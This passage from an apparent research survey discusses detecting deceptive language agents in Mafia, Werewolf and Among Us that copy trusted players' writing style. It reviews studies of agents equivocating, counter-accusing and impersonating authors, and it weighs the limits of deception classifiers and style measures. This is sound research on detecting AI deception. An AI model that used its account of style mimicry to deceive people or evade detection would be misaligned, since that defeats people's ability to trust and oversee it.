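# Detecting deceptive language agents that copy the communication style of honest players

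## Honest players, deceptive players and the copying of style

In hidden-role games such as Mafia (also called Werewolf) and Among Us, a few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone has to talk and vote. Language agents now play these games too. They are programs in which a large language model reads what has happened so far and writes the player's next message. An agent on the secret side needs the others to trust it, and one way to gain that trust is to write like a trusted player. Detecting this means comparing how players phrase things, separately from what they claim, and then working out whether any similarity is deliberate. No published classifier appears to do exactly this. The relevant evidence comes from research on deception in games, authorship analysis, tests of how well language models imitate writers, and research on how speakers adapt to each other, but each fits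 the problem only in part.

### One round of Mafia

Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, ran a text version of Mafia with 460 recruits. In a ten-player game, for example, the software secretly makes two players, Ana and Bruno, mafia and the other eight bystanders. Ana and Bruno learn who the other is, while each bystander learns only their own role.

Play starts at night. Ana and Bruno, the two mafia, have one minute in a private chat to pick a victim, and they choose Dev. In the morning the software announces that Dev is out, and the nine survivors have two and a half minutes to talk publicly. Ana knows that Carla is a bystander, but she writes that Carla has been strangely quiet. Others repeat this. Everyone votes in public, and Carla gets the most votes and leaves. The software then reveals that she was a bystander. Two mafia and six bystanders remain. The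 bystanders win if they vote out both mafia. The mafia win once they equal the bystanders in number, which would take two more rounds like this one.

Among Us replaces the night with a period in which crewmates (the honest side) walk around a map doing small tasks while impostors look for a chance to kill one of them unseen. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, play stops for discussion. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, built a text-only version in which every survivor gets a turn in each of three rounds of dialogue and then votes in private. The player with the most votes is ejected, and a tie ejects nobody.

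Versions of Werewolf differ in whether they reveal an eliminated player's role. The eight-player version in *Even More Deception* (2026) never does, so the group cannot check its past votes. When roles are revealed, everyone can see whose suspicions were right, and a deceptive player would presumably want to copy that person's style.

During the day the mafia have the same tools as everybody else: they can post messages and they can vote. The bystanders, for their part, have little to go on except messages and votes, and they hold the majority. A player who stands out for any reason risks collecting votes, so a deceptive player does well to sound like the rest. (Researchers do find differences between the language of the two sides, though modest ones.)

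### What "honest" means here

An honest player has no reason to hide their assigned role from the group, while a deceptive player's assigned role requires misleading the others about it. Ibraheem and colleagues make the same distinction based on incentives, since bystanders gain when the group's beliefs about who is mafia are true and mafia gain when they are false.

These labels describe players and don't indicate whether any given sentence is true. Ibraheem and colleagues distinguish a falsehood (a statement that is not true) from a lie (a statement the speaker does not believe) and from deception (getting someone to hold a false belief). Ana can deceive the group with true statements, and a bystander can sincerely accuse the wrong person. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its data, 5,404 public messages from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf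 between language models. The researchers know which players were wolves but have not verified any of the statements.

The definition is also harder to apply in their version of the game because some players on the honest side have special powers. The seer, for instance, learns each night whether one chosen player is a wolf. The seer works for the village but has a good reason to hide this role, since wolves who discover it can kill the seer that night. The word "honest" fits ordinary villagers best, and Cui and colleagues deal with the problem by restricting their main comparison to ordinary villagers and ordinary wolves.

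### Why deception researchers use these games

Outside a game, it is hard to know who was trying to mislead whom. Ibraheem and colleagues chose Mafia because they could observe everything people did and wrote while also knowing what each person stood to gain. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) build a three-dimensional Among Us inside Minecraft and call such games the canonical testbed for deception by language agents. The secret role gives a clear motive to deceive, and the closed rules let researchers observe and score each deceptive act.

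Milkowski and Weninger kept unusually complete records of 1,100 simulated games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of group size and number of impostors. They logged the prompts, the agents' written reasoning, their actions, their messages and the outcomes. They also assigned roles at random, so a systematic difference in style between impostors and crewmates comes from the role and its circumstances, not from a certain kind of agent ending up as impostor. In the nine-player Werewolf of *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), the software withholds the list of true roles from the agents throughout the game and uses it only afterwards, for evaluation.

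The logs don't record who copied whom. Each player's role is known, but whether one player's writing has shifted towards another's is a matter of interpretation. An agent's logged reasoning might mention a plan to imitate another player, but the lack of any mention would prove little. Researchers haven't been labelling this kind of copying by hand either. Ahn and colleagues' list of 23 deceptive acts, drawn from 48 game logs, doesn't include copying another player's way of writing. Two entries come close, but they involve movement and content rather than style. "Camouflage" covers impostors who mimic ordinary crewmates, for example by standing at a console and pretending to work. The other covers an impostor who turns part of a player's own defence into evidence against that player. Anyone who wants labelled examples of stylistic copying will probably have to produce them by telling some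 agents to copy and others not to.

### Style and content

A crewmate in a meeting might write "I was in Storage the whole time, and Red saw me there. I think we should vote for Blue." or "storage whole time, red saw me.. blue imo". Both messages have the same content, meaning the claims, topics, names and events they are about, but they differ in style. The second has no capitals, leaves out "I was" and "the", uses two dots instead of a full stop, and replaces "I think" with "imo".

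Another player might write, "I was in Electrical the whole time, and nobody saw me there. I think we should skip the vote." This message shares almost no content with the crewmate's but has exactly the style of her longer version. A detector of stylistic copying should group it with that version. A program that only counted shared words might instead group the two messages about Storage, Red and Blue.

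Style cannot always be separated from content. If the crewmate had dropped "I think", her message would have sounded more certain, which could count as a change in style or in what she claimed. Researchers often avoid this problem by studying function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "I" that appear in text on any topic. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) measures how far people echo the function words of whoever they are answering, and points out that the method would still work if all the content words were removed. Most of this echoing is unconscious. It is a form of accommodation, the ordinary tendency of speakers to become more alike in how they talk, and it is the main reason deliberate copying is hard to prove.

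### Three ways to copy

Stylistic mimicry means deliberately shifting one's style towards that of another participant or the group, here to gain trust. The target is the participant whose style the copier adopts. (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues use "target" more broadly, for whoever the speaker is replying to.) A detector can easily confuse pasting in someone's sentences with writing new ones in their manner. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) therefore recommends checking for overlapping content, so that near-verbatim reuse does not pass for imitation of style.

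Three situations go under the name of copying, and they call for different tools:

- **Copying one trusted player.** The group listens to Carla, who writes short, dry messages with no exclamation marks. Ana starts writing that way too, under her own name.
- **Copying the group's usual manner.** Ana has no particular player in mind. She picks up the slang, message length and tone that most of the table uses, so that nothing about her messages catches the eye.
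- **Claiming to be someone else.** Ana posts as Carla, perhaps from Carla's account or in a chat without names, and wants readers to believe that Carla wrote the message.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* suggests that good mimicry may have to reproduce at least two kinds of style, the individual author's and that of the author's domain. This is analogous to the difference between one player's style and the group's, though the paper's experiments concern authors, not players in a live conversation. Still, it would be surprising if an agent could sound like Carla while missing how people at her table generally write.

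Claiming to be someone else is the classic problem of authorship verification, which means deciding whether the same author wrote two sets of texts. This hardly comes up in Mafia, because the software prints the sender's name beside every message. When Ana copies the style of Carla or the group under her own name, the open question is whether she has moved her style towards theirs on purpose. A verification tool may still help, because if it mistakes Ana's recent messages for Carla's, it has detected a similarity between them, though it was not designed to determine how that similarity arose.

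A borderline case arises in Werewolf when a wolf falsely claims to be the seer and reports invented inspections, as real seers report real ones. The wolf claims another role but not another identity, so its name stays visible. The claim is content, but the customary way of reporting an inspection is partly style, and in that respect the wolf copies how the group expects a seer to sound. An honest seer will also sound like that, without copying anyone.

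### The task stated formally

The players are numbered from 1 to n. The input is the message history H, a list of entries (t, i, x), each meaning that player i posted text x at time t. The output is a score s(i → j) for every ordered pair of different players, where i is the possible copier and j the possible target. The score should be high when the evidence suggests that i copied j. With ten players there are 10 × 9 = 90 scores.

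The order within a pair matters. If Ana's style moves towards Carla's while Carla's stays the same, s(Ana → Carla) should be high and s(Carla → Ana) low. An ordinary similarity measure cannot separate the two directions, because it gives both the same score. Detecting whether a player copies the group requires one more score per player, comparing that player with all the others pooled, which brings the total for ten players to 100.

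H should contain only what an honest player could have seen, which excludes the mafia's night chat and the role list. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) had ten language agents play Mafia and another model guess the mafia from the daytime transcripts. It removed even the roles that the game reveals to everyone after each vote, so that the model could not identify a mafia member just by reading the announcement. A detector meant for use during play is also limited to the messages posted so far.

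Language agents write much more per game than human players do. In the data of Kao and colleagues, an average game between agents had about 269 messages of 110 words each, while an average human game had about 73 messages of 6 words each. That is roughly 3,000 words per agent and 45 per human, and 45 words is very little text for judging a player's style, let alone a change in it.

There is a precedent for scoring ordered pairs of speakers from a group transcript. Guo, Blundell and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Echo Chamber*, model how likely a person p is to use a word v in their n-th utterance. The expected probability is proportional to

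$$\beta_v^{(p)} + \sum_{q \neq p} \rho^{(qp)}\, \psi_{v,n}^{(qp)}$$

Here β is p's own habitual use of the word. The term ψ counts how often another speaker q has already used it, with older uses counting for less. The weight ρ, estimated from the transcript, measures how strongly q's words influence p's. Each direction has its own weight, so q can influence p without p influencing q. Guo and colleagues fitted the model to arguments before the US Supreme Court, the film *12 Angry Men* and meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee.

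The form of that output carries over to the game almost unchanged, with ρ from Carla to Ana replacing s(Ana → Carla), but its meaning carries over less well. The model uses the 600 most frequent word stems in each set of transcripts, including topic words, so a player who kept discussing Carla's theory in Carla's terms could get a high weight without changing style. Guo and colleagues were also looking for influence, which people mostly undergo unintentionally.

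### What a high score could mean

Someone who sees a high s(Ana → Carla) might conclude that Ana and Carla write alike, that Ana copied Carla, or that Ana copied Carla to deceive the group. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before it, and text alone gives the most direct evidence for the first. Given enough messages, one can measure how similar two players' styles are without concluding that either player copied or deceived anyone.

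To show that Ana copied Carla, one must also show that Ana's writing changed, that it became more like Carla's, and that nothing more ordinary explains the change. Accommodation is one ordinary explanation. The players may also have written alike from the start. All ten of Kao and colleagues' players ran on GPT-4o, and all of Milkowski and Weninger's ran on Llama 3.2. Language models tend to have recognizable styles, so players running on the same model probably resembled one another before they read one another's messages.

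Deceit also requires a motive, which comes from the player's role, and roles are hidden from a detector during play. After the game, a researcher can check whether most of the apparent copiers were mafia. Even then, a mafia member who sounds like Carla may have picked up her style unintentionally, as a bystander would, and a bystander may copy her on purpose just to fit in.

Kao and colleagues print an example in which an agent infers copying from a likeness, and guilt from copying, in half a sentence. The agent, Finley, has to choose a player to eliminate, and writes that it suspects another player, Kennedy, partly because Kennedy "mimics others' questioning without providing new insights". The remark is about the kind of question Kennedy asked, not about style. Finley was itself mafia, had mistaken the night kill for the daytime vote, and had the full list of roles in its prompt, which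 showed that Kennedy was a bystander.

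## Why checking what players say is not enough

Checking what players say can expose a lie, as when an impostor claims to have been in Storage but two crewmates saw it in Electrical. The case for looking at style starts with the situations where such checks fail. Players make many claims that nobody can check, deceivers can mislead without stating a falsehood, and honest and deceptive players accuse and deny in much the same words. A classifier trained on what deceivers talk about may also learn the vocabulary of a single game. Evidence supports each of these points, but the last one also counts against many measures of style.

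### Claims that nobody can check

Bystanders in Mafia argue mostly about things that the public record of votes, deaths and roles doesn't cover. Ibraheem and colleagues noticed that mafia members told the group there was too little information to eliminate anyone ("It's a little early to tell"), although they knew every role. The remark is insincere, but nothing in the game record contradicts it. Another mafioso suggested that a player, Jonathan, had killed Erin because she had accused him the day before. A bystander could have sincerely proposed the same theory.

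Girlea, Girju and Amir (2016), in *Psycholinguistic Features for Deceptive Role Detection in Werewolf*, make the stronger claim that Werewolf players can't lie about the course of events at all, because they discuss only what everyone has witnessed. That goes too far, since a wolf who poses as the seer can invent an inspection. But only the real seer knows for certain that it never happened, and if she speaks up, the others have one player's word against another's.

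Players can check more claims in Among Us than in Mafia, because they see whoever shares a room with them. Suppose an impostor kills someone in Electrical and then says it spent the whole time in Medbay. A researcher with the full log can catch the lie immediately, but the other players can catch it only if one of them was in either room. So a fact-checker's usefulness depends on the game, and it could do very little in a plain game of Mafia.

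### Misleading without a falsehood

*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019), a survey of research on deceptive writing, gives an example of a true statement that deceives. Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria. She did, but she also saw him leave, and she expects Bob to conclude that Jim may still be there. A program that checked her statement against the facts would judge it true.

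Milkowski and Weninger tried to measure how often their Among Us agents mislead in such ways. They had another language model, Gemini, sort meeting messages into falsification (saying something the speaker knows is false), concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) and equivocation (vague wording that is technically true but misleading). Their example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Equivocation made up 91.2% of the messages they counted as deceptive, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The remaining 6.0% were missing or impossible to classify. If these figures are right, a perfect detector of false statements would have missed more than nine in ten deceptive messages.

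The ranking is more credible than the exact share. The paper lists no category for honest messages, and it plots the mix of categories for crewmates as well as impostors, so some of the equivocation is probably ordinary vagueness from players with nothing to hide. Milkowski and Weninger compared Gemini's labels with those of two human coders on 50 messages. Gemini agreed with the humans 86% of the time, more than the humans agreed with each other (73%). But at a falsification rate of 2.2%, 50 messages would contain about one falsification, which is too few to show whether Gemini recognizes them. The agents also all ran on Llama 3.2, and other language models may lie more readily.

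It is also unclear how much this vagueness deceived other players. None of the three types of deception predicted which side won. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger take to mean that impostors become more evasive as suspicion grows. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more chances to write something vague.

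### Accusations and denials from both sides

An accused mafioso will claim to be a bystander, just as a real bystander would. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the game Mafia to little more than this problem. Its version, Mini-Mafia, has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. At night the mafioso kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. By morning the detective knows who the mafioso is, but the surviving villager does not. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote.

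In one of these games, the detective, Diana, announces that she investigated Bob and that he is the mafioso. Bob calls her claim "suspiciously convenient" and says he will vote against her. Alice, the villager, writes that she leans towards believing Diana but then votes against her, and the mafia win.

Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games with ten language models and found that mafiosi almost always answered the detective with a counter-accusation, whether or not it worked. The villager therefore usually has to choose between two players who accuse each other of lying. Success depended heavily on the villager's model, with Claude Sonnet 4 choosing correctly 50.6% of the time, about chance, and Grok 3 Mini 85.7%. The exchange therefore contains clues to who is lying, at least for models able to use them. Speaking order also affected the villager's choice, although it has nothing to do with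 who is telling the truth. Detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last.

The results fit a simple formula:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = v\,(m - d)$$

Here p is the probability that the mafia win, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The number m measures how well the mafioso's model deceives, d how well the detective's model conveys its information, and v how strongly the villager's model responds to the difference between m and d. If m equals d, the mafia win half the time, even though one of the two players is telling the truth. Costa and Vicente built this into the formula as an assumption, so it isn't a finding. But when they predicted win rates for combinations of models that they had left out of the fitting, the squared error was 76.6% lower than if they had guessed one half every time. In this game, knowing how skilful the speakers are helps a lot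 in predicting whom the villager will believe.

In a larger group, the two sides can sound alike, as Milkowski and Weninger's agents did. The researchers also had Gemini label each message by what the speaker was trying to do. Directives, which try to get the listeners to act ("Let's all check Electrical next"), made up 99.3% of crewmates' messages and 98.1% of impostors'. Messages that assert something as fact, including alibis, accusations and denials, made up 0.5% of crewmates' messages and 1.7% of impostors'. With almost 35,000 messages, this small gap is statistically clear, but an impostor would write such a message only about once in sixty. The labels were also unreliable, as three runs of Gemini agreed on only 40.9% of messages, compared with 87.2% when labeling types of deception.

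### How much a transcript gives away

What players say may still help identify the deceivers. Several groups have tested this by giving a model the game transcript and having it guess the players' roles.

Kao and colleagues compared 35 Mafia games between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people. They took the human games from Ibraheem and colleagues' collection of 44, leaving out 16 in which people failed to vote or had technical trouble. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day and named two players as mafia. The table gives the share of transcripts for which at least one of the two named players was mafia, with the number of transcripts in brackets.

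| Transcript up to | Games between agents | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% (35) | 46.4% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51.4% (35) | 57.1% (28) |
| Day 3 | 68.8% (32) | 73.9% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78.0% (9) | 62.5% (8) |
| All transcripts | 52.3% (111) | 58.6% (87) |
| Random guess | 37.8% | 40.3% |

In the agent games, which have ten players and two mafia, two players picked at random are both innocent with probability 8/10 × 7/9, or 62.2%, so the chance of picking at least one mafia member is 37.8%. GPT-4-Turbo named both mafia in 8.1% of the agent transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones, compared with 2.2% and 2.6% expected by chance.

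The data don't really support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models deceive better than people do. The overall gap is about six percentage points, and a rough calculation puts its standard error at about seven, even if we generously assume that all the transcripts are independent. They aren't, because each game is counted once for every day it lasted. The paper reports no significance test. Its abstract describes the result as consistent across game days, but on day 4 the agents were easier to catch than the people, though that comparison is based on only nine games against eight.

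The two sets of games also differ in much more than who played them. An average agent game contains nearly 70 times as many words as an average human one. Kao and colleagues argued that the length hadn't hurt GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy, since accuracy rose as the transcripts got longer. But each extra day also adds a vote and a death, and GPT-4-Turbo's stated reasons included both, so its accuracy could have risen in spite of the length.

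Its reasons also show that accusing others can count against an honest player. In one game it flagged Ronny, a bystander, as suspicious partly because he hinted that other players were steering the conversation. In another it flagged Elliot, also a bystander, partly because he had accused River and voted against him. River was mafia, so Elliot's accusation was correct.

*Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia* (Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues, 2020) reported a classifier that told mafia from bystanders among human players with 70.3% accuracy, better than the players themselves did. The one-paragraph abstract doesn't give the accuracy of a trivial strategy for comparison. In the data that Ibraheem and colleagues published in 2022, 76% of the players who said anything were bystanders. If the 2020 test set had a similar mix, always answering "bystander" would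 have been more accurate than the classifier.

The same problem affects the 2022 results. The two best models reached an accuracy of 0.74 on five test games with 39 speaking players, but 29 of those players were bystanders, so always answering "bystander" also gives 0.74. The models did show some skill at ranking the players in a game by suspicion. On average, they placed the real mafia at position 1.8 or 2.0, depending on the model, compared with 3.4 for random ordering. One of the two models uses a language model trained to continue a game as either a mafioso or a bystander, and compares how probable a player's actual messages are under each role.

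Ibraheem and colleagues then counted a few features by hand in five training games to see what that model might have picked up. Mafia members referred to other players 2.0 times per game on average, against 1.06 for bystanders. They asked whom to eliminate more often (0.4 against 0.1) and never expressed confusion, while bystanders occasionally did. These differences concern what people said at least as much as how they said it. They also make honest players who behave the same way look like mafia. In one test game, the model assigned its highest probability of being mafia, 0.98, to a bystander who kept naming and accusing others.

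Girlea and colleagues report by far the highest accuracy. They counted 19 features, such as hedges, negations, long words and emotion words, in 701 player records from 86 online Werewolf games. Werewolves produced 116 of those records. A simple classifier using these features was right 64.9% of the time. Adding parts of speech and sentence structure raised accuracy to 92.3%.

A jump this large is reason for caution. Because wolves were rare, Girlea and colleagues balanced the data by resampling, then tested the classifier by repeatedly training on nine tenths of the records and predicting the rest. If resampling duplicated some wolves before the split, the same wolf could appear in both parts, and a classifier with many grammatical features might label it correctly only because it had trained on the same record. The paper describes the balancing before the testing and mentions no safeguard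 against this overlap. The 64.9% is probably a better guide to what such features can do, though duplicates could have inflated it too.

### Cues that fail when the subject changes

Psychologists had linked words for sensing, such as "see", with lying, but in the Werewolf games that Girlea and colleagues studied, werewolves used fewer of these words than the village side. One explanation they offer is that Werewolf has a seer, whose night-time inspections the players call "seeing". A word that might be a cue to deception in a witness statement is a technical term in this game. A classifier trained on these transcripts could use it to identify werewolves without learning anything that would help in Among Us.

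Researchers who measured style instead of topic words ran into much the same difficulty. For *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues collected 568 true and false statements from 287 students in five experiments. In three, students gave their real opinion on abortion and also argued for the opposite one, on video, at a keyboard or by hand. In the fourth, they described people they liked and people they disliked, both honestly and as if they felt the opposite. In the fifth, half the students "stole" a dollar bill and all the students denied taking it. The researchers excluded word categories that reflected the topic, such as religion and death, and used a program to count words in the remaining 29.

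Across the five experiments, liars used fewer first-person singular and third-person pronouns, fewer "exclusive" words (such as "but" and "except"), more negative emotion words and more verbs of motion. Newman and colleagues suggest that liars distance themselves from what they say, feel guilty or tense, and have less attention left for fine distinctions. An equation based on these cues classified 67% of the abortion statements correctly, while human judges classified only 52% correctly. Over all five experiments, the equation was right 61% of the time.

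Newman and colleagues calculated both of the equation's figures on the same data they used to fit it. In a harder test, they fitted an equation to four experiments and applied it to the fifth. Accuracy was 59%, 59% and 67% on the three abortion experiments, but the training data always included the other two abortion experiments. It was 53% on the descriptions of friends and 48% on the mock theft, neither of which differs reliably from chance. Some cues even reversed between topics. Liars used "I" less than truth-tellers when arguing about abortion but slightly more when denying the theft, and people lying about their friends used fewer negative emotion words. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the signs of lying from the signs of lying about abortion.

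The words associated with deception vary across studies and settings. Of the studies Gröndahl and Asokan survey, five link deception with more first-person pronouns and four with fewer. Ott and colleagues found that fake positive hotel reviews contained too many positive words and fake negative ones too many negative words, which suggests that the word choice reflects the writer's aim rather than guilt. In Larcker and Zakolyukina's study of misleading statements by company executives, deception was associated with certainty words among chief financial officers but with hesitation words among chief executives.

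Gröndahl and Asokan have a plausible explanation for some of these contradictions. Deceivers usually want to persuade, and they often lack first-hand experience of what they describe. Someone inventing a hotel stay may write "I" a lot to sound like a real guest, or avoid it because there was no stay to describe. Which they do will depend on the situation. In their survey, Gröndahl and Asokan conclude that there is no evidence of a stylistic sign of deception that holds across subjects, although certain cues may still help within one kind of text.

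Their survey covers written English and appeared in 2019, before today's language agents existed, but the later game studies give little reason to overturn its conclusions. In Girlea and colleagues' data, werewolves used more exclusive words than the village side, whereas Newman and colleagues had found that liars used fewer. Ibraheem and colleagues say their trained models would not apply to other cases of deception. The psychological explanations for the cues, such as guilt and mental strain, also may not apply to language agents at all.

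### Judging the offer

If deception has no style of its own, Gröndahl and Asokan recommend examining content more cleverly. Their examples include checking whether a suspected troll's comment matches the news article it cites and looking for reviews that repeat one another. They admit that such comparisons don't reveal what the writer intended, and they suspect that text alone may never do so.

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more ambitious method for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a country on a map of Europe, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player can promise support and attack instead. The method turns a message into a formal proposal, which consists of the move the sender wants from the recipient and the move the sender promises in return. It then estimates the proposal's value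 using a component of CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy at human level.

Call the recipient i and the sender j. Let $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a_j$ be the moves in the proposal, $a_i$ the move that i would otherwise make, $a_j$ what j might do instead of keeping the promise, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ the future rewards that CICERO expects for each player. Wongkamjan and colleagues compute

$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j)$$

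$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j)$$

$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

Bait is what the recipient gains by going along with an honest sender. Switch is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks the promise, and Edge is what the sender gains when the recipient believes the promise and the sender breaks it. If all three are high, the offer is tempting to the recipient and the sender has good reason to break it. A small neural network combines the three values with a numerical summary of the message's text, so some of its success may come from the text.

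In a test on 1,000 messages between human players, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies, the new system flagged 20 messages and was right about 19. Its precision was 0.95, but it caught only 24% of the lies. A Llama model, which also saw the board and CICERO's predicted moves, flagged 45.5% of all messages and caught 55% of the lies. Its precision was 0.095, hardly better than the 0.08 expected from flagging messages at random. On a larger collection that includes games between people and CICERO, human reviewers confirmed 73% of the new system's flags.

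This is a strong result for checking content, but the system missed 61 lies, and 41 of them contained no explicit proposal. False excuses and declarations of loyalty give it nothing to evaluate. Much of the talk in Mafia also contains no proposals, and proposals to vote for a player are harder to value than proposals in Diplomacy, where everyone can see the board. The value of voting out Carla depends on her role, which the honest players don't know.

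### Likeness to one person

The case for style often rests on the claim that deceivers write alike, so it needs a narrower claim. If deceivers have no common style, a detector can't find them by comparing each player with a general profile of a liar. It could still detect stylistic mimicry, which requires that Carla writes in a recognizable way and that Ana's messages come to resemble hers.

Gröndahl and Asokan treat recognizing individual authors as a separate question and are more optimistic about it. They consider it a realistic threat to anonymity, especially when there are only a few candidates. Among the studies they review, Zheng and colleagues identified the right author out of 20 with 97.69% accuracy, using 30 to 92 articles from each. Narayanan and colleagues found the right one among 100,000 blogs in over 20% of cases. A ten-player game has fewer candidates than either study, but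 a human player in Mafia may write fewer words in a whole game than one of those articles contains. Gröndahl and Asokan also warn that people change their style from one situation to another, which makes them harder to recognize.

Comparing players within a single game avoids part of the problem that made the general cues fail, because Ana and Carla are discussing the same deaths and votes. But shared topics also make everyone's messages look alike unless the detector filters out the topics, for instance by replacing topic words with neutral symbols (content masking). A classifier trained on examples of imitation could still learn habits specific to one game or model.

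A measure of stylistic similarity would also miss every deceiver who doesn't copy anyone. When players make testable claims, testing them is still the better method. If an impostor lies about which room they were in, two witnesses who saw them elsewhere are stronger evidence than any similarity in punctuation. Style becomes useful when Ana makes no testable claims and her short, dry messages read increasingly like Carla's.

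## How language agents copy a style and how close they come

For Ana to write like Carla, the language model behind Ana has to imitate one particular writer. Models are worse at this than their fluency suggests, at least when they have only a few samples to work from. In tests on product reviews, emails, text messages and tweets, authorship tools rejected most of the imitations. Models trained on a person's own messages did better. Imitation is also easier in some ways in a hidden-role game.

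### How a model picks up a style

A language model writes one word at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text in its context (its input plus whatever it has written so far). If the context is full of short messages without capitals, the model is likely to write another one. The simplest way to imitate someone's style is therefore to give the model samples of their writing and ask for more. A prompt can also describe the style, for instance as dry and brief with no exclamation marks. Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on the target's texts until it reproduces the target's habits without needing samples in its context.

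Agents in a game see samples of the other players' writing without asking for them. Kao and colleagues gave each agent the transcript so far whenever it had to decide whether to speak, and again when it wrote a message. Ana's context therefore includes messages from Carla and everyone else, whether or not Ana is trying to copy Carla. Ana may drift towards the group's general style without being told to. Copying Carla in particular probably takes something more, such as a line in Ana's prompt telling her to write like the most trusted player.

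An agent given writing samples to imitate can copy their content as well as their style. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put an agent running on Llama 3.1 into Mafia games with people and tried showing it messages from past games as examples of how players write. The agent began using the names of players from those games, so the researchers dropped the examples.

An unusual style can also come from an agent's designer. *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (2024) gives its agent a recognizable way of talking just to make the game more fun.

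### Six models and a hundred reviewers

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara tested six models that were available in January 2026. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers whose style varied little between reviews, and took six reviews of roughly 700 words from each. A model read three of the six and wrote a new review about a kind of product that the three didn't cover, then did the same with the other three. Each set of three was used with two prompts. The simple prompt told the model to learn the writing style, while the complex one also named features such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and forbade copying sentences or phrases. Each model therefore wrote four imitations per reviewer, or 400 in all, and the six models together wrote 2,400.

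To measure closeness, Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers (a style embedding) so that texts by one author get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists u and v is

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. In a larger set of human-written reviews, two by the same person were 0.1967 apart on average, and two by different people 0.3713. The two groups overlap, and a cut-off of 0.2648 separated them best. An imitation passed if it came closer than that to the reviews the model had read.

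| Model | Mean distance, simple prompt | Mean distance, complex prompt | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3052 | 0.2955 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3845 | 0.3695 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.4484 | 0.4495 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.4661 | 0.4505 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.4874 | 0.4797 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.4470 | 0.5323 | 1.5% |

Gemini's overall average distance was 0.3003, which misses the cut-off but is smaller than the usual distance between two different people. Claude's imitations were about as far from their targets as a random other reviewer's writing would have been, and those of the remaining four models were further away. The detailed prompt made little difference, except to Grok, which did much worse with it. Even a distance of 0.1967 would have been a loose match, since each reviewer's own six reviews were on average only 0.1313 apart.

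These reviewers were probably easier to imitate than most people. For five of the six models, the more a reviewer's own texts varied, the further off the imitations were (correlations of 0.38 to 0.66). This is partly a mathematical effect, because a new text tends to be further from a scattered set of samples than from a tight one. An unusual style made no reliable difference. If the pattern holds in games, the easiest player to copy is one who always writes in the same style, even if that style is ordinary.

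### Reused sentences

Gemini's lead looks much less impressive given how closely some of its sentences match the sample reviews. Gupta and Ishihara compared the sentences of each imitation with those in the three sample reviews. One of their scores, the Jaccard score, divides the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share by the number of different sequences in the two together, so identical sentences score 1. Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part" after reading "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". These sentences share five of their ten different sequences, from "to implement it" to "the hard part", so they score 0.5.

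People repeat themselves too, so Gupta and Ishihara also compared each reviewer's first three reviews with the other three. They found 58 identical sentences, and the highest Jaccard score per reviewer averaged 0.330. Gemini's imitations contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples under the simple prompt and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying, or between three and four per review. Its highest Jaccard scores averaged more than 0.9. Claude's imitations contained only 11 identical sentences under the simple prompt and 17 under the other.

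Most of Gemini's success therefore probably comes from reuse. Its imitations also came closer to the target when they shared more vocabulary with the samples (a correlation of −0.405 between shared vocabulary and distance), a pattern no other model showed. But Gupta and Ishihara didn't rescore Gemini's reviews without the reused sentences, so nobody knows how much worse Gemini would have done. Claude's 2.5% is better evidence of imitating style without pasting.

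Reused wording is the easiest trace of copying to look for, because ordinary text matching will find it. But an exact match in a game is often weak evidence, since Mafia players all eventually write things like "who are we voting". A matching sentence is good evidence of copying only if it is so long or unusual that two players would be unlikely to write it independently.

### Emails, text messages and tweets

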